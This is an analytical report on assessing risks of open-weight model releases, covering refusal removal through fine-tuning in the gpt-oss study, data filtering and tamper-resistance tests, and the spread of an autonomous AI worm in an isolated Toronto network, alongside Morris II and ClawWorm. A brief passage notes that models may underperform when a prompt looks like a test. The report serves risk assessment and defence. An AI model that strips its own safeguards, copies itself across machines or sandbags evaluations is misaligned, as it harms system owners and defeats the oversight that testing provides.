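If defences instead halve the yearly chance at the end of every fifth year, the total risk is about 5%. Over the first ten years, the two cases are hard to tell apart, with a total of 4.9% if the yearly chance is constant and 3.7% if it declines. Most of the difference comes later, when the constant risk keeps adding up and the declining one adds almost nothing. So for a hazard that defenders cannot patch, an assessor may not be able to tell from the first few years of evidence whether the risk is constant or declining.

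### The case that released models soon stop mattering

Someone could accept that a released model can't be recalled and still argue that its persistence matters little. Attackers who have a choice will use the best model they can get. If open models keep trailing the closed frontier by a few months, a better free model will soon be available than any that a developer publishes today, and the old copies will then add nothing to the risk, however many survive. Defences will also improve. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, expects newer models to attack software that older models wrote. By the same reasoning, an ageing open model will increasingly face software that stronger models have written and checked.

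The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that societies rarely do much to prevent a disaster but react strongly once the first damage is done. He predicts that criminals will cause some billions of dollars of damage with open models, and that governments will step in long before the internet collapses. He thinks this holds even for bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so a small attack should lead to a ban before a large one becomes possible.

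The obsolescence argument is sound when the hazard can be patched, the model only matches other open models, and new models are released steadily. Otherwise, it has several weaknesses.

When a better model replaces an old one, as has happened with image generators, the old model's capability remains available. Some tasks also require only a certain level of capability. If an old model can break into a clinic's unpatched server, the clinic is still exposed after a stronger model appears, although the old model no longer adds marginal risk because an attacker could use the stronger one instead.

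Obsolescence shrinks the benefits of a release as well as the harms. If an equivalent model will be freely available in four months, researchers and hospitals gain only four months of use from a release now. A short lead is therefore not by itself a reason to publish.

Alexander's argument is hard to reconcile with the argument from obsolescence, because models become obsolete only while developers keep publishing better ones. If governments react to the first serious harm by banning new open releases, the best model already in circulation may remain the best one freely available for years, and a lead of 4 months could become one of 36 months or more. Alexander could answer that this last model would still be too weak for the worst attacks because the ban would have come early, but that depends on early attacks giving enough warning. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he says the main risk to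 his argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention first.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse, and that one such incident could end openness altogether. People who value open models therefore have their own reason to want caution before the first disaster.

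### When small additions compound

How much harm a release adds depends on what other developers would have published anyway. Their decisions are not independent, because each release sets a precedent for the next. Each developer can therefore correctly find that its own release adds almost no harm, even though the releases together add a great deal.

Suppose ten developers publish equivalent models one month apart, and if none of them had published, the capability would not have been freely available for another 36 months. Suppose also that its availability adds 2 units of risk a month. Assessed separately, the first release adds 2 units, because the second developer would have published a month later, and the other nine add nothing, because an equivalent model is already available. The separate assessments total 2 units, but the ten releases together add 72.

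Each assessment is correct for a developer who cannot influence the others. A government that can regulate all ten should base its decision on the 72 units, and so should the developers if they can agree on a common limit. Much of the dispute over marginal risk arises because those who defend a release usually consider the effect of one company's decision, while those who oppose it consider the effect of the practice of releasing models.

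Compounding also works across models that differ. If ten releases each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The 9.6% figure assumes that the ten risks are independent, which may not be true. If all ten models would help the same few attackers do the same thing, the other nine add little to the risk from the first, and the total could stay close to 1%. If each model helps with a different kind of attack, such as attacking power grids or making a toxin, the 1% chances add up almost in full. The total could exceed 9.6% if one release makes another more dangerous, for example when attackers use a strong coding model to build better tools around a biology model.

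An assessor should ask which attackers and attacks a release adds, and whether earlier releases already enabled them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether accumulated capability growth warrants a different release threshold. This review needs a fixed starting point because the usual baseline rises with every release.

### Signs that the time horizon was too short

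An assessment that treats the open-weight lag as the lifetime of the risk has too short a horizon. An assessor who concludes that a release matters for four months because open models are four months behind implicitly assumes that someone else will publish an equivalent model on time and that the harm from that model can be ignored. If no equivalent has appeared by the fifth month, the estimate was too low.

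If users can do with this year's tools what last year's test found impossible, and nobody has changed the model's weights, the test measured only what people could get out of the model at the time. AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because its testers made no special effort to optimise them. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever the training methods, the tools or the ability to act without supervision change materially. Developers can't correct copies that have already been released, but defenders can learn from a new test what to prepare for.

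The typical mistake in estimating defenses is to count a hazard as gone once a fix exists. Even in software that updates itself, the hazard remains during the patch gap. If nobody updates a piece of equipment, the harm can continue for as long as it is in use, so the time horizon should match the equipment's working life. A biological hazard may have no such end date, and an assessor who assumes that defenses against it improve as fast as they do in software will stop counting the risk far too early.

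Before publication, an assessor can check how much an estimate depends on the time horizon by doubling the horizon and recalculating. In the example where the yearly chance starts at 0.5% and defences halve it every five years, going from 10 years to 20 raises the total only from 3.7% to 4.6%, so the shorter horizon had captured most of the risk. If the yearly chance stays at 0.5%, the total rises from 4.9% to 9.5%, which means the estimate depends mainly on the horizon the assessor chose.

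## Testing the model and its built-in safeguards before release

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that shortly before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI's researchers then trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, after which it scored above their estimate for human experts. Anyone who downloaded the weights could have attempted the same. The paper notes that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after a determined attacker modified it.

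### Which safeguards survive the download

The developer of a closed model can surround it with filters that block dangerous questions and answers. People who run a model's weights on their own computers can leave those filters out, so only safeguards built into the weights come with every copy. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says they are useful mostly against accidents and unsophisticated users.

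Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, but attackers can remove it in minutes, as the *Financial Times* did with Llama 3.3. Users can also weaken it by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. An assessor should therefore assume the refusals are gone and ask what the model can do without them, and what further training could add. Evaluators can answer both questions with worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train the model themselves to find out how dangerous someone with bad intentions could make it.

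### Choosing the attacker

Evaluators have to decide which attacker to imitate before testing a model, because tests of the same weights can give opposite results on a student's budget and on a state's. Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing every attacker by six attributes. Evaluators would fix the description in advance, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that nobody can choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. The table describes the attacker in OpenAI's study using Zhang's attributes.

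| Attribute | Attacker in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skilled in machine learning, but unable to build such a model from scratch |
| Prior domain knowledge | Enough to collect training data on harmful tasks |
| Organisational capacity | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong systems for further training |
| Financial capacity | At least $1 million for computing |
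| Time horizon | Not stated |

The missing time horizon matters because attackers' tools and hardware will probably keep improving for as long as the weights are around.

The person who alters a model may not be the person who uses it. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice could not do the fine-tuning that Wallace and colleagues did, but could download the result if an expert published it. A realistic test therefore has someone with an expert's skills and money train the model, and then has someone with a novice's knowledge ask it for help.

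### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they judged the model to be far from the framework's High level in that area. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its weights are adjusted to favour whatever earned a high score. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without lowering scores on general science questions. For biology, the researchers also trained the model to search the web as it worked, and gave it a mix of public and internal question sets. The model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols,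 so they had o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

They compared the tuned model with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it asks about | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | The stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About equal to all three |
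| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Why an experiment failed | Worse | Better than all three |

TroubleshootingBench is probably the hardest of these tests to pass by recalling published text, because PhD biologists wrote its questions from protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. gpt-oss also led the other open models most clearly on this test, even before the extra training. That result is somewhat at odds with the study's conclusion that the release would add little.

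OpenAI ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a practice system to find hidden text. On harder challenges meant for professionals, the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking. For example, the model spent too long on slow commands or abandoned a promising approach too soon.

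These cyber results no longer describe what open models can do, as GLM-5.2 showed in 2026 in the simulated attack on a company network.

A score based on one attempt also understates what a patient attacker can achieve. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They considered this feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching published code for flaws, but thought it would likely deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on someone else's live system.

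OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not achieved this in either field. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

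### A baseline that moves

Özcan and colleagues objected in *Transformer* that OpenAI had relied on a shifting standard and its own internal rules, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of the release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

The complaint about a moving target applies mainly to the comparison with other open models. OpenAI wrote the High threshold and can rewrite it, but the threshold doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. In contrast, each release can raise the baseline set by the best open model so far, and steps that look small individually add up. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

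OpenAI also fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss. Competing models would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the comparison likely overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing capabilities. Overstating this is the more cautious error when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous someone could make the models already in circulation, and the next developer will use that unknown level as the baseline for judging what its own model adds.

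### Letting outsiders test the weights first

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider full-access audits and control over the training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. Auditors who can only send questions to a model cannot find out what further training would do to it. With full access, they can fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings. Attackers will have the same access as soon as the developer publishes the weights, so the developer gains little by denying it to auditors beforehand. Auditors can work on the developer's own machines to avoid creating copies that might leak.

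OpenAI gave outsiders a smaller role. SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests, but OpenAI did the fine-tuning and its own advisory group reviewed the results. An independent team might have tried other methods and would not have been judging its employer's product.

Even a good audit can only show that a particular team failed to make the model dangerous with particular methods. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A report should therefore say whom the evaluators imitated, what they tried, how much they spent and what they left out, and give the margin of error on each score.

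Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some of their margins of error were several percentage points wide, which makes it hard to tell whether two models really differ. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models act at lower test scores than developers of closed models do, partly because nobody can add protections after release.

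Few developers publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six described some effort to keep unsafe material out of training, though in some cases only in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with the weights, and none reported training a model to resist it. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but an outside assessor cannot count it in their favour.

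### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Attackers can easily undo refusal training because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Developers can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject, which takes more work than getting it to stop refusing.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test the effect of filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They compiled a list of terms that often appear in such text and flagged every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, while a milder version used a small classifier to put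 harmless ones back during the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions related to biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It soon stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

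Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle for a serious attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour (an illustrative assumption). O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand. They expect good training data to be the larger obstacle, since the collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including the accompanying tests. But only one group has to pay, because it can then share the retrained model with others.

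Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information while the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they received the relevant summary with the question, as they might from a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

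It is unclear how much this weakens filtering in practice. O'Brien and colleagues note that if dangerous text is easy to find, a person could read it without help from a model. A model that can look up a subject may also be much less capable on that subject than one that has learned it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than laypeople at finding answers to specialist questions online, and suggest that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

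Filtering can keep out precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, such as those of a specialised science. It has done little to prevent insulting language or a general tendency to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. So the evidence for filtering is best in biology, where defenders have the fewest ways to patch a hazard after a release.

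Filtering a model's training data can make little difference, even in biology. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several other biology datasets. To see the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter, and complain that developers publish too little about their filters to show which details.

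Other research in 2026 supports filtering but makes its advantage look less certain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The study compared filtering with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose knowledge. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text after filtering individual tokens as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, so the much larger advantage they found may depend on the subject, the model or the safeguards they chose for comparison. With every method, restoring the knowledge in larger models took a smaller share of the compute used to train them, and unlearning weakened fastest as models grew.

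*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, in which developers adjust the weights against the unwanted subject while the model is still learning everything else. In a small model, this made the subject harder to teach later, and combining suppression with filtering reduced general ability less than suppression alone did. The experiments used medical knowledge, models of up to about a billion parameters, and a single training run for each model, so they are early evidence at best for large models and real hazards.

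Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since a biologist may need the same knowledge as an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers confine such knowledge to a small part of the weights and remove that part before release. They can still offer the complete model to trusted users. The paper also cites an experiment with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left virus genomes out of its training data. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of its dual-use capabilities, so filtering may offer limited protection when attackers can get the same data elsewhere.

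### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In one form of tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Others try to build models that lose their usefulness when someone fine-tunes them for harmful purposes.

Hossain and colleagues tested such defences in 2026 by running nine kinds of attack on 21 models, five of which had some form of protective training. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack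 that worked best against it, and the unprotected models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

TAR, a defence that trains against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the protected model got about 18% of the general questions right, compared with 45% for the unprotected one. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

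Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) is meant to make a model less capable if someone fine-tunes it for harm. For the two models on which Hossain and colleagues report the comparison, the average score under malicious attacks with SDD was within 0.04 of the score without it. They did not count attacks that badly damaged the model, so they must have found ways to make it harmful without triggering the intended loss of capability.

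Most of these models were small, but larger models did not seem better protected. In a preliminary test with one kind of attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best resistance confirmed by other teams is only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Transformer*, Özcan and colleagues called it far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant training, and Casper and colleagues suggest that it might work better if developers ran it for longer or during the original training. That is a reason to continue the research, but an assessor deciding on a release now should give the method very little credit against a capable attacker.

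Built-in protection may help more against accidental removal of safeguards than against deliberate removal. One of the protected models scored 0.26 on average after training on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for its unprotected counterpart. Some companies that adapt a protected model for ordinary work might therefore remove fewer of its safeguards by mistake.

### How a test goes wrong

Almost any safeguard can look good against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no defence in the same experiment brought any model's score below 0.82. An assessor can detect this problem by checking whether the score was still rising with the attacker's budget when the evaluators stopped, which would mean they had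 not found the worst case.

Testing too few kinds of attack has a similar effect. Results for one attack with one group of settings leave most of the risk unmeasured. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but that supplying a short text got around the safeguard. If they had reported only the first result, readers would not have learned about this weakness. Most research on tampering still concentrates on fine-tuning. People can also remove parts of a model, compress it or merge it with another, and Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against attackers who use these techniques deliberately.

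Test scores sometimes measure the wrong thing. On a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues got 46% of the answers right by always choosing the longest option, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. Evaluators can also mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. When Hossain and colleagues pushed one attack on Qwen3-8B to its limit, the model complied with harmful requests, but its score on general questions fell from 59% to 18%, so its answers would probably have been of little use to a criminal.

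Models can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this has become more common, so a model may do worse in an evaluation than it would for an attacker. To detect this, evaluators can check whether the score jumps after a little training that taught the model nothing new, or whether results change when the same task is reworded as ordinary work. Fine-tuning gives some protection, since earlier studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that a few examples were often enough to bring out a hidden ability. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it works by strengthening successful attempts, so it can't bring out an ability if the model fails every time.

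## Estimating whether AI-driven malware would keep spreading

Worst-case fine-tuning shows what a model can do for one determined attacker, but not whether malware built on that model would keep spreading once the attacker was no longer involved. Continued spread depends on how quickly each infected machine infects others and how quickly owners clean infected machines, and an assessor can't determine either rate from the model's weights.

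### When an outbreak dies out

Suppose that an infected machine infects β other machines a day and stays infected for D days on average. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of machines it infects before someone cleans it:

R = β × D

If β is 0.1 and cleaning takes 20 days, R is 2 and the outbreak grows. If cleaning takes 5 days, R is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. A worm that spreads half as fast has the same R if owners take twice as long to clean up, so a slow worm can still persist for a long time.

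An outbreak with R below one can still do a lot of damage and last a long time. One infected machine leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections in all, counting itself, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. An outbreak that starts with N infected machines takes roughly ln(N) / (1/D − β) days to fall to one. With 1,000 infected machines, a β of 0.1 and cleaning in 5 days, that is about 69 days. If infection and cleaning both happened a hundred times more slowly, R would still be 0.5, but the outbreak would last about 19 years.

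An outbreak can die out by chance in its early stages even when R is above one. In the simplest model, where machines infect others and recover at random but at constant average rates, this happens with probability 1/R if the outbreak begins on one machine. With an R of 2, half of such outbreaks die out. If the worm starts on five machines, all five chains of infection must die out for the outbreak to end, and the probability drops to about 3%. An accidental escape from a laboratory may therefore die out, while a criminal who launches the same worm from many machines would almost certainly succeed.

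R also changes as the outbreak goes on. Once most vulnerable machines have the worm, each copy finds fewer new targets, so R falls towards one and the total levels off. What happens next depends partly on how owners clean up, because a machine becomes a target again if they remove the worm but leave the weakness that let it in.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a non-AI worm, provides the best record of how long a worm can last. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch, and the worm may have reached almost nine million computers by then, according to estimates cited by SecurityWeek.

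Technology companies and researchers then took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions and pointed them to a sinkhole, a set of servers that recorded every machine that connected. The malware's makers lost control of most of the machines and eventually abandoned them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole's records to study clean-up in 62 countries. One machine can appear under several IP addresses within a week, so the study compares hourly counts, which largely avoid counting it twice.

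In most countries, the worm's infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. They then fell by a fairly constant percentage each year. The median decline was 37%, and countries ranged from about 23% to more than 50%. National clean-up centres made no visible difference. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, even though the patch was free and nobody was controlling the worm.

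If infections fell by 37% a year, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one. R is below one throughout such a decline, but few people would say the worm was dying out. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so the owners of infected machines were less likely than other people to upgrade. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

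Infections left by an abandoned worm can also indicate which machines are vulnerable to active malware. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's records with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%, which is high given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet subscribers.

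The researchers tried standard epidemic models on their data but decided against them. Such models usually assume constant rates, which is reasonable for a few weeks but not for six years. In some countries, several different combinations of rates also fitted the data equally well. An assessor can use R to judge whether an outbreak would grow this month, but shouldn't project an R estimated in the first week over a decade.

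### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm that the researchers built and released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines at the University of Toronto. The machines represented a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. The researchers gave each one at least one common weakness, such as unpatched software or a default password. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers do not name. The model fits on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

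The researchers started the worm on one machine and let it run for seven days without human help. They did this 15 times, with these average results:

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Host exploited, with full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Working copy launched on the host | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. But that percentage is 23.1 out of the 31.3 weaknesses found, and 23.1 out of the 33 hosts is 70%. The 62% figure is more useful for estimating spread, because a machine that the worm controls but hasn't copied itself to doesn't yet run a copy that can attack others.

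Single attempts often failed. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because its plan was sensible but its code was faulty. Once it had control, it copied itself 88% of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37% in his newsletter Import AI (2026). Repeated attempts made up for many of the failures, as different copies of the worm kept returning to hosts where earlier attempts had failed. If attempts were independent, four at 37% would give an 84% chance of at least one success. They probably were not independent, since the worm had still not copied itself to about 13 of the 33 hosts after a week.

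Three hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers let the worm retrieve published information about the flaws as it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters for estimates of how long a released model stays dangerous, because weights from 2025 supported attacks on flaws published in 2026.

Guan and colleagues argue that their results challenge earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which found open models too weak to be a serious cyber threat. They attribute the difference to the software around their model, which supplied information that a small model lacks, whereas OpenAI focused on fine-tuning. The two sets of tests had different targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that software. An assessor estimating the worst case should test the model with both better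 training and better software, because an attacker can use both.

### Why one patch or one provider does not stop it

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and patched machines were safe from that attack. The Toronto worm instead looks for whatever weakness each machine has, so fixing one flaw protects only the machines that have no others.

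Suppose that five unrelated weaknesses each occur on 20% of machines. A worm that can use only one of them can reach 20% of machines, and fixing that weakness everywhere stops it. A worm that can use all five can reach about 67% of machines, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Fixing one weakness everywhere lowers that share only to about 59%. If R was 2 and falls in proportion to the share of machines the worm can reach, it drops to about 1.8. To bring R below one, owners would have to fix four of the five weaknesses on every machine.

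An AI company can't switch off the Toronto worm either, because the worm runs its model on the machines it has infected and needs no account. Infected machines without a suitable processor send their queries to infected machines that have one. If one of the machines running the model goes offline, others take over. But if owners cleaned all of them, the remaining copies of the worm would have no model to choose their attacks with.

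Some future worms might lack this independence. Anthropic has warned of programs that could use stolen accounts to reach commercial AI services, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. Such a worm could use a much stronger model, but the provider could close the accounts. An assessor should therefore ask where a worm would get its computing power before assuming that nobody could cut it off.

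### How quickly owners would have to clean up

The Toronto experiment allows a rough estimate of β. The worm went from one host to about 20 in seven days, and if growth was exponential, the daily rate was:

β = ln(20) / 7 ≈ 0.43

Nobody cleaned any machines during the experiment, so the rate reflects only new infections. R falls below one when D is less than 1/β, so owners would have to clean infected machines within about 2.3 days on average. The table applies the same rate to an outbreak that has already reached 20 machines in a larger network.

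| Average time to clean a machine | R | What happens to the 20 infections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.43 | They fall to one in about 5 days |
| 2 days | 0.86 | They fall to one in about 6 weeks |
| 1 week | 3.0 | They multiply until targets run short |

The difference between one day and two matters even though both are below the threshold. If an outbreak takes six weeks to shrink, owners can become careless in that time, or someone can release an improved version.

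The figure of 0.43 is an average for the week. The worm reached half the network in about five days, which gives a rate of 0.56 and a limit of 1.8 days. Growth was also closer to linear than exponential at first, so new copies added less to the rate than the simple model assumes, and the earliest copies probably spread faster than the week's average. However, all the experiments used a shared pool of processors, and Guan and colleagues warn that a real worm starting with a single processor might have to wait for computing power and spread more slowly. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about two days", and that estimate applies only to that network and worm.

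An average clean-up time can also hide the few slow clean-ups that keep a worm spreading. Suppose that owners clean 90% of infected machines after one day and the other 10% after 60 days. The average is 6.9 days, and R is about 3, even though nearly all owners acted well within the limit. A company assessing whether it could stop such a worm should therefore look at both its typical clean-up times and its slowest ones, including those for forgotten printers or test servers.

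### How a real network would differ

The experiment measured how well the worm could attack machines that were all vulnerable, reachable and undefended. These conditions probably make β much too high for a well-run network.

Every host had a planted weakness, but a real network also contains machines the worm could not exploit. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the infection rate fell in proportion, β would be 0.043 and owners would have about 23 days to clean up. The true effect could be smaller or larger, depending on how much time the worm spent on machines it couldn't enter.

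All the hosts could also reach one another. Many organisations divide their networks into segments, so that a machine in accounts cannot contact the machines that run a factory. Guan and colleagues call their open layout a worst case and expect that even basic segmentation would limit the worm substantially. Segmentation lowers β by leaving each copy fewer targets and may end the outbreak within one segment, even if R there starts well above one.

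The test network had no antivirus software, active firewall or security staff. These defenses would lower β by blocking some attacks and shorten D by revealing infections. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make it harder for malware to spread through a real company than through a laboratory. He may be right overall, but old systems and inconsistent settings also tend to create weaknesses.

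The need for graphics processors would also limit the worm's spread. Five hosts on the test network were designated as having one, which is more than many small offices have. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts. On a network without such a machine, the worm would depend on infected machines elsewhere, and a firewall might block the connection.

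Other conditions made the worm weaker than a criminal's might be. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so it left obvious traces that monitoring software could detect. A malicious version could give defenders far fewer of these signals (The Hacker News, 2026). Concealment would barely raise β, but it could lengthen D from days to months because owners do not clean up infections they have not noticed. The worm also used a small model from 2025, and better open models have appeared since.

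The experiment gives a reasonable idea of how this kind of worm spreads when unopposed. It provides almost no evidence about D, which depends on how well the worm hides and how closely owners watch their computers. An assessor has to estimate D from the record of real clean-ups, and Conficker's suggests that it ranges from days in a well-run company to years on a neglected home computer.

### Worms in AI assistants and software packages

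"AI worm" can also mean malware that attacks AI applications. Morris II, which researchers presented in 2024, is text that spreads through AI email assistants. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes how an attacker emails the text to a victim, whose assistant stores it and includes it when drafting a reply. In tests, Morris II extracted credit card details and social security numbers. ClawWorm, from March 2026, spread from one AI agent to another by changing settings that persist between sessions.

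The Toronto worm differs, The Hacker News explains, because its language model is the attacker's tool rather than the target. This affects who can bring R below one. A company that runs an email assistant for millions of people could protect them all at once by changing how the assistant handles suspicious text. That change wouldn't stop the Toronto worm from finding weaknesses in machines with thousands of different owners. Agents that people install and configure themselves, such as ClawWorm's targets, are probably in between, since the fix may depend on each user.

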